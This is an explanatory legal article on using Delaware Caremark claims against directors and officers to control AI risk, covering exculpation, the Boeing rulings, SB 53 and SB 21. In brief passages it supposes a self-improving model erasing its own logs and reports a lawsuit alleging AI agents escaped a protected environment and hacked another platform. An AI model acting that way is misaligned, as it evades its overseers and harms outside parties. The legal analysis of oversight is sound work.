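# The limits of Caremark claims against directors as a means of controlling AI risk

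## What is a Caremark claim, and why has it been proposed for AI risk?

In a Caremark claim, shareholders accuse a company's directors or officers, under Delaware law, of failing in bad faith to oversee the company. The name comes from a 1996 decision about a health care company, Caremark International, and the best-known cases since have concerned money laundering, contaminated ice cream and unsafe aircraft. Some lawyers and scholars now argue that such claims can also be brought against the boards of companies that build or deploy advanced AI, and that the threat of personal liability could make those boards attend to safety.

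### Delaware, derivative suits and directors' duties

Each American state has its own corporate law. The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs the relationship between its directors and shareholders, wherever the company has its offices. Many of the largest US companies have chosen Delaware, mostly for its long record of precedent and its specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, where judges decide cases without juries. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), a blog on constitutional law, OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its main operations in California.

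Directors owe their duties to the company, so the company has the right to sue when they breach those duties. But the board decides whether the company sues, and boards rarely sue their own members. A derivative suit allows a shareholder to sue on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. Delaware's judges restrict these suits because each one, as Justice Holland wrote in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), quoting an earlier case, "impinges on the managerial freedom of directors." Before suing, a shareholder must therefore ask the board to act or show that asking would be futile.

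A Caremark claim alleges that a director breached the duty of loyalty, which is the duty to act in good faith for the company, by consciously ignoring a known duty. The more familiar breach of loyalty is self-dealing, where a director profits from both sides of a transaction, but a director who consciously ignores a known duty is disloyal even without personal gain. The separate duty of care requires directors to be informed and attentive, and they breach it only through gross negligence. The distinction matters because a company's charter may include an exculpation clause, which can remove directors' liability in damages for breaches of care but not for breaches of loyalty.

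The claim comes in two forms. Either the directors never set up any system for bringing the company's risks to their attention, or they had a system and consciously ignored the warnings it produced, which lawyers call red flags. Both forms require bad faith, which directors seldom admit in writing. Shapira (2024) explains in *Conceptualizing Caremark* that judges have to infer a director's state of mind from outward evidence, such as how central the risk was to the business and how clear the warnings were. Shapira also describes a related claim, the Massey claim, in which directors knowingly approve a plan to profit by breaking the law. This is not strictly a failure of oversight, but litigants often plead the two together, and several of the recent suits over AI look more like Massey claims than Caremark claims.

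### Four decisions

Before 1996, Delaware law required little oversight from directors. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the state's Supreme Court held that directors had no duty to run a "corporate system of espionage" to catch wrongdoing by employees unless they had some cause for suspicion.

*In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) changed this. Federal investigators had spent four years looking into whether the company's employees had broken health care laws, including a ban on paying for patient referrals. Shareholders sued the directors for breach of the duty of care, and the parties settled. Chancellor William Allen only had to decide whether the settlement was fair, but he also wrote that a board must make a good-faith judgment that the company's reporting system will bring it the information it needs in time. He added that only a "sustained or systematic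 failure" of oversight would show the lack of good faith that liability requires. Allen found that Caremark's directors appeared to have followed procedures to keep themselves informed, and he held none of them liable.

Ten years later, *Stone v. Ritter* made the standard binding. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $40 million in fines and $10 million in civil penalties, mainly because employees had not reported suspicious transactions. The federal agency that polices money laundering had found that the bank's program "lacked adequate board and management oversight." The shareholders conceded that no red flags had reached the directors, but argued that the board had set up no proper controls. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal of their suit. It endorsed Allen's test and added that a director who fails it breaches the duty of loyalty. This was a change, because the plaintiffs in *Caremark*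 had pleaded a breach of the duty of care, as the law firm Morris James points out. Exculpation clauses could therefore no longer block oversight claims. The claims remained very hard to win, however, and this one failed despite $50 million in penalties and a regulator's finding against the board.

For more than a decade afterward, courts routinely dismissed such claims, and Shapira recalls that many lawyers and scholars saw the doctrine as a "toothless tiger." That changed with *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries, a large ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. It recalled every product, shut every plant and laid off more than a third of its workers. Shareholders also lost money, because the shutdown left Blue Bell so short of cash that it had to accept an investment that diluted their stakes, according to Justia's *Marchand v. Barnhill,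 et al*. One shareholder, Jack Marchand, obtained the company's internal records. Management had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, according to VanHofwegen's case summary, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, but Marchand said the board's minutes for that year mentioned none of them.

The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed, holding that Marchand had adequately alleged bad faith because, on the facts pleaded, the board had made no real effort to monitor a "mission critical" issue. A mission-critical risk is so central to the business that the board itself must have a system for hearing about it. Food safety plainly qualifies for a company that makes only ice cream. The ruling let the claim go forward but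 did not find that any director had acted in bad faith.

The last of the four, *In re McDonald's* (2023), concerned officers, the executives who run a company from day to day. McDonald's had dismissed its head of human resources amid allegations of sexual misconduct and a failing workplace culture. The Court of Chancery held that officers also owe a duty of oversight, within their own areas, and must report red flags to the board. Again, the court ruled only on whether the complaint could stand and did not find anyone liable. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) describes an early 2026 decision that ignoring clear signs of sexual misconduct can support a claim against both directors and senior officers.

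### The argument for applying the claim to AI

Part of the appeal is that AI has few binding rules of its own, and a Caremark claim needs no new statute. It also threatens directors personally, not only the company's funds. Corporate law used to leave matters like product safety and data privacy to regulators, but Shapira shows oversight suits moving into those areas, against the boards of Boeing, Facebook and Walmart among others.

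*The Ungovernable Machine*, a March 2026 post from Stanford Law School, applies the argument to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes its own code, models or training procedures so that later versions are better at making further changes. The post counts a system only if its changes last and compound from one version to the next, and humans check few of them. AI laboratories are the clearest candidates, but a logistics firm whose routing agent rewrites its scheduling code overnight might also qualify.

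Caremark claims have been proposed for AI risk partly because the companies closest to building such systems are almost all Delaware corporations, so Delaware's duty of oversight binds their boards.

If food safety is mission-critical for Blue Bell, the ice cream maker in *Marchand*, then the safety and controllability of AI should be mission-critical for a company whose products all depend on it. On this view, a firm with many product lines cannot avoid the comparison by pointing to its size, because a fault in the underlying AI would spread to every line at once. The comparison is reasonable but untested. The paper calls AI safety a "plausible candidate" for this treatment and notes that no court has given it. *Marchand* involved an immediate physical danger in an industry with settled safety regulation, and Delaware's courts have not automatically extended the idea to software. California's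 SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, provides some of the missing regulation for the largest developers.

If a court accepted that AI safety is mission-critical, the board would need its own channel for safety information, since at Blue Bell the managers' knowledge did not excuse the directors' ignorance. This is harder with self-improving systems than it was with listeria, because each round of changes can overwrite the records that connect what the system did to a decision and a responsible person. Without tamper-proof logs, managers have nothing to audit and so nothing to report. In the author's view, directors need not understand the architecture, but before the system goes into use they must insist on logs, human approval of changes and regular reports.

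Bad faith is the hardest part to prove. The paper argues that companies switch off logging or drop human approval on purpose, because monitoring is expensive, so the resulting lack of oversight is deliberate. But a decision by engineers does not show a conscious choice by directors, who may never have heard of it. The paper later accepts this and says that a governance failure alone does not meet the standard. A plaintiff's best evidence would be a record showing that directors went ahead without demanding controls after someone specifically warned them that a design would make the system impossible to monitor.

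That concession may be unnecessary. As far as the complaint showed, Blue Bell's directors had received no warnings, and the claim survived because they had set up no way to receive any. An AI developer whose board had no safety committee, no schedule for discussing safety and no safety reports would be in much the same position. But few large developers are likely to be so careless. If a board has even a modest reporting system, plaintiffs must rely on the second form of the claim, which requires them to show that the directors received a warning and consciously decided to ignore it.

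If all the premises hold, directors are personally liable. Consciously neglecting a mission-critical risk breaches the duty of loyalty, so an exculpation clause does not protect them. Under *McDonald's*, the same reasoning applies to a chief technology officer or chief AI officer, who is more likely than any director to see an internal report that a model has begun erasing its logs.

*Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog by law professor Pierluigi Matera, deals mostly with companies that use AI to spot fraud, screen complaints or watch for breaches of the law. In these companies, the software affects which warnings reach the board. Matera argues that this changes the evidence of good faith but not the legal standard. Directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that never appeared, so a missed risk alone proves nothing against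 them. But they can consciously ignore signs that the monitoring has broken down, such as a drop in the system's alerts while whistleblowers and regulators are raising more concerns.

Courts would look for minutes that record real discussion, periodic tests of the system, and a clear process for reporting problems to the board. Matera acknowledges in *Algorithmic Oversight* that such records may help either side. The Caremark doctrine gives boards a reason to set up oversight and document it, but a board that has done so in good faith has a strong defense even if its AI causes serious harm.

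### Where the courts stand

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a Caremark claim over AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). No report of such a ruling had appeared by early December.

Shareholders have begun to sue boards over AI, but in federal courts outside Delaware, and not about safety. In April 2026 a union pension fund sued the directors and officers of Adobe, a Delaware corporation based in California, over a small language model trained on a dataset that allegedly included pirated books. SEIU Pension Plan Master Trust's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) uses the language of Caremark when it calls the copyright suits against other AI developers "blazing red flags." But its main charge, that the defendants adopted "an unlawful business strategy," is closer to a Massey claim. The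 dispute about Delaware duties came before a federal court in California because the fund joined its state-law claims to federal securities claims.

Similar suits followed. One filed against Microsoft's board in June alleges copyright infringement and misleading statements about the company's AI products, according to The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on directors' liability and insurance. Daily Journal's *Apple investor sues board over alleged AI piracy, stock buybacks* (2026) covers another, filed against Apple's board in August. Neither is likely to produce Delaware law, because Microsoft is incorporated in Washington and Apple in California. In November a shareholder sued 13 directors and officers of Alphabet, Google's parent, over pirated training data and the collection of voiceprints, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026).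 Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks the early cases may be "feelers" to see how courts respond, ABA Journal's *Big Tech companies facing new wave of lawsuits over copyright and AI* reports.

The closest Delaware case to one about software safety is a derivative suit accusing the leaders of Roblox, a gaming platform, of insider trading and of failing to protect children. Law360's *Roblox Brass Seek Exit From Insider Trading, Child Safety Suit* reports that they have asked the court to dismiss it on the ground that the board consistently monitored safety risks. An AI developer would probably raise the same defense.

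Two lawsuits over AI safety in November 2026 were brought against the companies directly, not by shareholders suing directors. In one, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They allege that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not notice for days. In the other, filed on November 16, the State of California sued OpenAI over its safeguards (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). These suits could still matter to a later Caremark claim, because a director who has read such a complaint will find it hard to say they were never warned.

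Critics of relying on Caremark claims object that bad faith is very hard to prove and that exculpation clauses shield directors from damages for anything less. They add that the demand rule, Delaware's 2025 amendments and companies' moves to Texas and Nevada keep many claims from being heard. They also doubt that these suits can do much about harm to everyone else, since the money goes to the company, usually after the damage is done.

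## What must a shareholder prove, and what do exculpation clauses rule out?

A shareholder who wants damages from directors for poor oversight must in practice prove bad faith, because almost every public company in Delaware has a charter clause that removes directors' liability for careless decisions. This is a serious obstacle in AI cases, since a board that mishandles a dangerous model is more likely to have been rushed or over-optimistic than to have neglected safety knowingly.

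### Exculpation clauses

In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held a company's directors liable for approving its sale too hastily. Many companies were already struggling to insure their directors, and the state legislature responded a year later by adding section 102(b)(7) to Delaware's General Corporation Law. It lets a company's charter include a clause that eliminates or limits directors' personal liability for monetary damages, except for disloyalty, acts in bad faith, knowing violations of law or improper personal gain. Such a clause therefore mainly covers breaches of the duty of care.

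Suppose the directors of an AI developer skim a report that a new model can write effective malware, ask no questions and approve its release. A court might well call that gross negligence. But if the company's charter has an exculpation clause, it cannot recover damages from the directors, and a judge will dismiss a damages claim that alleges nothing worse. The clause does not rule out an injunction, though a shareholder would have to learn of the decision in time to stop it.

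Until 2022, exculpation clauses could protect only directors. Delaware then extended the section to officers, and dozens of law firms urged their clients to amend their charters. But the extension does not protect officers against Caremark claims. Under the Delaware Code, a charter still cannot limit the liability of "an officer in any action by or in the right of the corporation," and this includes Caremark claims because they are derivative.

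Zeberkiewicz and Greco, whose law firm helped write the amendment, say in *Amendments to the DGCL Permit Officer Exculpation* (2022) that the drafters had merger litigation in mind. In those cases, shareholders sue directly, on their own behalf. Courts had been dismissing the claims against directors because corporate charters protected them, while the executives who had prepared the same merger documents had to keep defending themselves.

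The extension also covers only certain officers, and a head of AI safety might not be among them. It covers the chief executive and a few other named posts, executives identified in the company's securities filings as among its most highly paid, and anyone who has agreed in writing to count as an officer for this purpose.

In *Sticky Charters*, Frankenreiter and Talley (2026) measured how many companies adopted exculpation clauses. They collected 5,651 charters and charter amendments from 2,296 Delaware companies and used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to find each exculpation clause and classify it as covering officers or only directors. They corrected some of the results by hand. Two research assistants then read a sample of 120 documents and agreed with the dataset in 97% of cases.

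By July 31, 2024, only 459 of the 2,150 companies with an exculpation clause, or 21.3%, had one that covered officers. Clauses covering directors spread much faster. In a sample of 180 Delaware companies on the New York Stock Exchange, more than 90% had adopted one within a year of the 1986 law. The difficulty of amending a charter does not seem to explain the difference. Frankenreiter and Talley also found charters for 77 companies that went public after the 2022 change and could write their terms more or less from scratch, and only 39 of those charters covered officers. Share prices also moved little when companies proposed covering officers. Frankenreiter and Talley favor two explanations but cannot tell from their data which is right. Companies may be waiting to see how courts and investors react, or the clause may be worth little to many of them, partly because it excludes derivative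 suits.

Executives are therefore more exposed to liability than directors. An executive who carelessly fails to act on a safety warning does not breach Caremark duties, because in *Segway v. Cai* (2023) the Court of Chancery required bad faith for officers too. But the company can still sue that executive for gross negligence, and no charter clause can prevent it. This partly answers the objection about exculpation, since the executives who run model testing usually know more about the danger than any director does. However, the board normally decides whether the company sues, and Zeberkiewicz and Greco expect most boards to keep that power.

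### Bad faith and gross negligence

Delaware's courts define gross negligence in corporate cases as something close to recklessness. Directors act in bad faith only if they know they are not doing their duty, so recklessness is not enough, even about a catastrophic risk. In *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, Vice Chancellor Zurn (2026) quoted an earlier case in calling bad faith "qualitatively different from, and more culpable than" gross negligence.

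Recklessness means disregarding a known, substantial and unjustifiable risk, whereas bad faith means disregarding one's duty as a director. For example, a director may be reckless if they think a model could well help someone attack a hospital network but vote to release it because a competitor is about to launch something similar. But if the director sincerely believes that the release serves the company, a Caremark claim fails, since on Zurn's account directors who believe they are reasonably performing their duties in shareholders' interests do not face oversight liability. The standard is especially hard to meet in AI cases because many people who run AI companies sincerely believe that it is better for them to build the technology than to leave it to others.

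Directors cannot escape liability simply by professing good intentions. Judges infer knowledge from circumstances, and a warning can be so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. But courts presume good faith until the plaintiff pleads specific facts against it, and they accept even a flawed response to a warning as evidence that the board was trying to do its duty.

### The two Boeing decisions

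Zurn has decided two suits against Boeing's board, with opposite results. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) concerned the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The claim against the directors survived, and the parties then settled. As part of the settlement, Boeing created a board committee on aerospace safety, set rules for reporting to it, and promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise. These terms suggest what the shareholders thought the earlier board had lacked.

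In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to make a repair and not put them back. Eight people had minor injuries. Federal aviation regulators identified 97 alleged instances of noncompliance at Boeing and a supplier, and the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement that had spared it prosecution over the crashes. Three pension funds sued, arguing that the board had seen dozens of red flags.

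Zurn dismissed the suit on August 13, 2026. By then the board was discussing airplane safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The pension funds' complaint recounted, over 95 pages, what management had told the directors in those years. Zurn concluded from this that the board was doing what *Caremark* requires, and that treating the volume of reporting as evidence of disloyalty would punish directors for good practice.

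None of the individual warnings qualified as a red flag. Reports of an inexperienced workforce and late repairs described business problems, not violations of law. The board knew that regulators had sent Boeing formal notices, but the plaintiffs did not show that it knew what they were about. Other warnings, such as those about debris left inside aircraft, concerned real safety problems unrelated to the missing bolts. A red flag must be "sufficiently similar" to the later harm, and general risks do not qualify.

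Workers use stamps to certify that they have completed a manufacturing step. The board knew that false or mistaken stamps were a compliance problem, that their rate had held steady from 2021 through 2023, and that management's efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn still found no red flag, because management was continuing to work on the problem and had not told the board that the board needed to act.

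An AI developer's board could make a similar argument. A typical safety report might cover jailbreaks, security weaknesses and odd behavior in testing, with a plan for reducing each. If the model later caused a disaster, the plaintiffs would struggle to match any warning to the harm unless someone had specifically predicted that kind of disaster, and then the directors could point to the plan for reducing the risk.

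The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) welcomed the ruling as a reminder that a documented, good-faith oversight system protects directors. Yim, Cohen and colleagues thought it might narrow directors' and officers' liability (*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*).

The two cases can also be read together in a way more favorable to Caremark claims. The first suit helped to produce a safety committee and regular reporting, which proponents of such claims for AI want boards to have. On this reading, the second suit failed because the first had worked. But Boeing still delivered an aircraft without the bolts. The doctrine can make a board pay attention to safety, but it has little influence over what the company does next.

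### Business risk and breach of law

Shareholders face another obstacle when a warning concerns a dangerous act that no law forbids, as many AI safety warnings do. Courts leave business risks to directors' judgment but are much less forgiving about illegality. In a 2023 case that Zurn quotes, the court wrote, "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." The difference arises because no director may knowingly cause a company to break the law, however profitable that would be.

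The closest case to AI is *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), usually known as *SolarWinds* after the software company whose directors were sued. Hackers had compromised the company's product, and shareholders said the board had neglected cybersecurity. The court accepted that cybersecurity was mission-critical for an online company but dismissed the claim. It reasoned that where the law imposes no obligation, how much to spend on stopping criminals is a business decision. No Delaware court had imposed liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though the judge could imagine an extreme case where directors' bad faith might lead to liability.

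Many of the worst harms people fear from AI also involve criminals, who might steal a model or use it to build weapons. *SolarWinds* concerned crimes against the company itself, so it does not settle what a board owes when criminals use the company's product against others. A court could still reason, as in *SolarWinds*, that without a statute the board decides how much to spend on preventing misuse.

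Courts ruled similarly in later cases. *2024 Caremark Developments*, by Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, describes four dismissals from late 2023 and early 2024. ProAssurance, an insurer, had set aside too little money for claims, which the court treated as a business decision that went badly. At Segway, the warnings concerned customers and sales. The Skechers case was about executives' use of company jets. Only the Walgreens case involved substantial allegations of illegality, over billing for insulin pens that patients had not been prescribed. The Walgreens board had monitored the investigation, and the company had eventually fixed its software. The allegation that the response came too late did not show bad faith.

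In *Marchner v. B. Riley* (2026), a financial company lost money on its investment in a business whose head was later implicated in fraud at another firm. Sultanian (2026), in *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims*, explains that the supposed red flags, such as falling projections and debt downgrades, were signs of a bad investment rather than illegality. The court would not require boards to detect fraud at outside companies. It also refused to hold directors liable for what they should have noticed, because liability requires actual knowledge of a legal violation. The exculpation clause barred the remaining claim, which alleged careless research before the deal.

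### How far do AI safety laws change this?

Legislatures are turning some AI safety questions into legal ones. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Every developer of frontier models must also publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. If a developer's framework promises certain tests and the board learns that staff skipped them, the directors know about a possible violation of law, and a plaintiff no longer has to argue that they made a poor business decision.

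This reply is good but limited, because SB 53 is mainly a transparency law and does not require a model to be safe. Each developer writes its own framework, and a vague one is hard to violate. A company could follow its framework exactly, disclose the remaining risks and lawfully release something dangerous. Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less need not have a framework, and most companies that only use AI have none of these duties.

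A violation would also have to be serious and connected to the harm. If a developer reports one incident a week late and a different failure later causes a disaster, *Boeing* suggests the late report will not count as a red flag. The reply would be much stronger under a law that prohibited releasing models above some level of danger.

### How often do claims survive?

Lawyers tend not to give figures for how often Caremark claims survive dismissal. Weinstein and colleagues write that the Court of Chancery historically dismissed them "almost always," then allowed several to proceed in the years before 2024. Most of those claims involved egregious facts and followed a disaster, usually one that had killed people or damaged their health. In 2023 the Delaware Supreme Court revived a claim against the directors of AmerisourceBergen over the opioid crisis, even though a federal court had found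 after a trial that the company had complied with the law.

That pattern offers some hope to anyone who sues after an AI catastrophe, since judges may be slower to dismiss a case when many people have died. But a plaintiff who survives dismissal may still lose. The first *Caremark* trial, against Blue Bell's directors, ended only in late March 2026, thirty years after the *Caremark* decision. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, even though testimony had raised doubts about the company's reporting system.

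### One release, three boards

Suppose safety staff at a large AI developer conclude that its next model could help people with little training attack electricity networks. The company releases the model, attackers use it to black out a region for a week, and the company loses most of its customers. Whether its shareholders have a claim depends on what the board knew and what the law required.

(a) The staff take their warning to the board. The directors discuss it for an afternoon, hear that competitors have similar models, and approve the release with some extra filters. No law forbids the release. This claim would almost certainly fail. The warning was specific and closely matched the harm, unlike many of the warnings in *Boeing*, but it was about danger, not illegality, and the board responded to it. Even if the directors were reckless, the exculpation clause protects them from damages.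 The plaintiffs' best hope would be a remark in the Skechers case that for some very large risks "there is only one right answer: to take tangible action addressing that risk," but the directors would say that the filters were tangible action.

(b) The staff warn their managers, but no safety report reaches the board, which has no committee or schedule for receiving one. This is a much better claim because it resembles the one against Blue Bell. It might survive a motion to dismiss even if the directors had occasionally heard about safety. In a case against the drug maker Teligent, the court let a claim proceed because managers had decided whether and when to tell the board about compliance problems, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*. A developer whose chief executive chooses which test results the directors see could have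 the same problem.

The directors would answer that AI safety is a business risk, so they had no legal duty to monitor it. SB 53 weakens that answer for a developer of this size. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, and a total absence of reporting is good evidence of that but doesn't prove it. The plaintiffs might have a stronger claim against the managers who held the warning back, because the charter cannot excuse the managers' gross negligence.

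(c) The company's lawyers tell the board that its published framework requires another round of tests and that releasing the model without them would violate SB 53. The directors approve the release anyway, because the delay would cost too much. This is the strongest claim, but it is a Massey claim and not really about oversight, since the reporting system worked and the directors chose to break the law despite the warning. Zurn still treats it as the most extreme form of a Caremark claim. Under either name, neither the business judgment rule nor an exculpation clause protects directors who knowingly violate the law.

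Few boards will leave such a clear record. The Boeing plaintiffs also argued that the directors had put profit before compliance by approving production targets that the factories could not meet safely, but they never alleged that the targets broke the law. In the original Massey case, a mining company's chief executive had openly defied safety regulators. A careful AI developer would instead ask its lawyers whether the framework could be read to allow the release, and directors who honestly relied on plausible advice that it could would not be acting in bad faith.

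## How does a claim reach court, and what have SB 21 and moves to Texas and Nevada changed?

Before a Caremark claim can proceed, the shareholder must show that the board is unfit to decide whether to bring it. That takes internal documents, and SB 21, a 2025 Delaware law, lets shareholders see fewer of them. Companies can also reincorporate in Nevada or Texas, where the law gives directors more protection. Most of the main AI developers are still incorporated in Delaware, so for now SB 21 matters more to them than moves to other states.

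### The demand rule

A shareholder can ask the board to sue, but few plaintiffs do, because boards usually refuse and courts rarely overturn a refusal. Plaintiffs instead plead demand futility, meaning that too many directors are compromised for the request to be worth making. They must support this with specific facts in the complaint, before discovery, when each side must hand over documents.

Since *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), Delaware judges have asked three questions about each director:

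1. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
3. Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

A yes to any one question disqualifies a director. If at least half the board is disqualified, the shareholder may sue without first asking the board to do so. On a board of seven, that means at least four directors.

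Suppose an AI developer has seven directors: the founder, who is also chief executive, the president, a venture capitalist and four outsiders. The chief executive kept a safety warning from the board, and a disaster followed. The chief executive probably faces liability. The president owes their job to the chief executive and so lacks independence. The venture capitalist has backed every company the chief executive started, and the judge accepts that this tie is too close. That disqualifies three directors from deciding whether the company should sue, and the plaintiff needs a fourth from among the outsiders. None of the outsiders has ties to the chief executive or made money from the misconduct, so the plaintiff must show that at least one of them faces a substantial likelihood of liability.

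The company's exculpation clause is decisive here, because a director faces no likelihood of liability for carelessness that the charter excuses. In *Zuckerberg*, a pension fund alleged that Facebook's directors had been careless in approving a share plan that the company later dropped. The Delaware Supreme Court held that a claim the charter barred could not disqualify them. The plaintiff in the example must therefore plead facts suggesting that an outside director acted in bad faith.

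The four outside directors probably attended the same meetings and read the same papers, so a judge is likely to disqualify all of them or none. In an oversight case, the facts that show bad faith also show that a demand on the board would be futile, which partly answers the objection that the demand rule keeps good claims out of court. But the plaintiff needs those facts at the start of the case.

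Changes to the board can also defeat a suit. Judges assess the directors in office when the shareholder sues, and someone who joined after the disaster is not liable for it. If the developer had replaced all four outsiders between the disaster and the suit, the plaintiff could disqualify only three directors. Even a plaintiff who establishes futility may later lose control of the case, because the board can appoint a committee of independent directors to investigate the claim and ask the court to dismiss it.

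*Albert Richards v. CNI Holdings, Inc*, a dispute described by Mitchell (2026), shows how plaintiffs can struggle to get the documents they need to plead futility. Richards sued in California over a merger that he said two insiders had rigged. The defendants replied that the company had three new directors, and the court told him to amend his complaint because he had not pleaded futility as to any of them. When he asked for documents that might help, the defendants objected, citing a case which held that plaintiffs cannot use discovery to build futility allegations and should instead use the "tools at hand," such as a books-and-records request.

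### What SB 21 changed

A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing through such a request needs a "credible basis" for suspecting it. This is the lowest burden of proof in Delaware law and requires only some evidence that wrongdoing may have occurred. In March 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that judges may in exceptional circumstances consider evidence that emerged after the request (Rosenello and Brown, 2026, *Hindsight Is 20/20*). That could help shareholders when the facts of an AI accident come out slowly.

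Which documents the shareholder can see is a harder question. Section 220 did not define "books and records" before SB 21, and the law firm Cooley recounts that judges gradually extended the term from formal documents to emails and texts, some many years old. SB 21 defined it as nine categories: the charter, the bylaws, minutes of shareholder meetings, communications to shareholders generally, minutes of board and committee meetings, materials given to the board or a committee in connection with their actions, annual financial statements, certain agreements with shareholders, and questionnaires about directors' and officers' independence.

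A three-year limit applies to shareholder minutes, communications to shareholders and financial statements, but not to board minutes or board materials. A shareholder can therefore still trace how a board handled a safety problem over a longer period.

| Records sought | What the shareholder must show |
|---|---|
| The nine listed categories | A proper purpose, pursued in good faith; a reasonably particular description of the purpose and the records; records specifically related to that purpose |
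| Substitutes for certain missing records, such as board minutes | All of the above, and that the substitutes are "necessary and essential" to the purpose |
| Anything else, including most emails and texts | The requirements for listed records, a "compelling need," and clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are "necessary and essential" |

Wright (2025), a magistrate of the Court of Chancery, was the first judge to interpret the new section, in *Robert F. Moran v. Unation, Inc*. According to A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220*, Wright read "compelling need" to mean that the records are pivotal to the shareholder's purpose and that the listed documents cannot supply the information. Clear and convincing evidence makes a point "highly probable, reasonably certain, and free from serious doubt," a standard that is hard for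 a shareholder to meet without having seen the emails.

SB 21 did not alter the Caremark standard, so directors who consciously neglect their duties are as liable as they were before. The Delaware General Assembly's official summary, *SB 21* (2025), lists amendments to only two sections of the corporation statute, section 144 (on conflicted transactions) and section 220.

The amendments to section 144 may still affect demand futility. Courts now presume that a listed company's directors have no conflict in a transaction if they are not a party to it and meet the stock exchange's criteria for independence. A plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" to rebut this. *New Day, New Rules* (Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, 2026) reports that Vice Chancellor Lori Will ruled in *Ayers v. Foley* in June 2026 that the presumption also applies outside section 144. If other judges follow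 Will, the venture capitalist in the example would be much harder to disqualify. The ruling should matter less where plaintiffs accuse the outside directors themselves of bad faith, because those directors' ties to the founder are then irrelevant.

Shareholders challenged SB 21 under Delaware's constitution, mainly because it limits the Court of Chancery's power to grant relief over conflicted transactions and applies to past deals. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law on February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. The court noted that the questions before it did not involve the law's changes to section 220.

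### Does SB 21 hurt some claims more than others?

SB 21 may hinder claims that directors ignored red flags more than claims that the board had no oversight system. A plaintiff can support a no-system claim with what is missing from the minutes, as Marchand did against Blue Bell, and minutes remain available. To prove that directors ignored a warning, however, a plaintiff has to show that it reached them and what they made of it, and the best evidence may be in their emails.

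The most useful decision so far concerns a merger in which Dayforce, a payroll software company, agreed in 2025 to sell itself for about $12.3 billion. Its proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before their vote, described discussions that did not appear in the board's minutes. Some had taken place in executive sessions, for which the company kept no separate minutes. In *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc*, Mitchell (2026) found a credible basis to suspect wrongdoing but refused to order the company to produce emails and notes that might have filled the gaps, because the shareholders had not proved that such records existed or that they were necessary and essential. Mitchell did order the company to produce financial forecasts that the board had reviewed.

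Renck (2026), in *Another "Minute About Minutes"*, writes that such discrepancies used to be an "open sesame" for shareholders seeking informal materials. The same reasoning would help an AI developer whose directors discussed a dangerous test result in an executive session, kept no minutes and continued the conversation by email. Even a shareholder with good grounds for suspicion would probably see no record of the discussion.

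The wording of the list may also cause a problem, because it covers materials given to the board in connection with "actions taken," and in a typical red-flag case the directors received a warning and did nothing. A company could argue that a safety memo that led to no decision falls outside the list. The shareholder would answer that the directors did act, by approving the release or the budget at the same meeting. None of the court decisions discussed here settles this.

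But the difference is easy to exaggerate. Informal documents were already the exception before SB 21. Morris James' *Scarantino v. The Trade Desk, Inc* (2026) describes a case under the old section in which a magistrate allowed a shareholder to see only formal board documents. Law360's *Del. Justices Back Trade Desk In Nevada Records Fight* reports that the Delaware Supreme Court later agreed that the company did not have to produce directors' emails. Many warnings also reach directors in formal presentations, which remain available. The plaintiffs in the 2026 Boeing case could recount at length what management had told the board, and they lost for other reasons.

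Claims that no system existed also carry some risk of early dismissal. A company may insist that all the records it hands over be treated as part of any later complaint, which lets its lawyers cite passages the plaintiff left out. Companies often secured this condition before SB 21, but the statute now expressly allows it. If the minutes mention AI safety a few times a year, the company can use them to seek dismissal.

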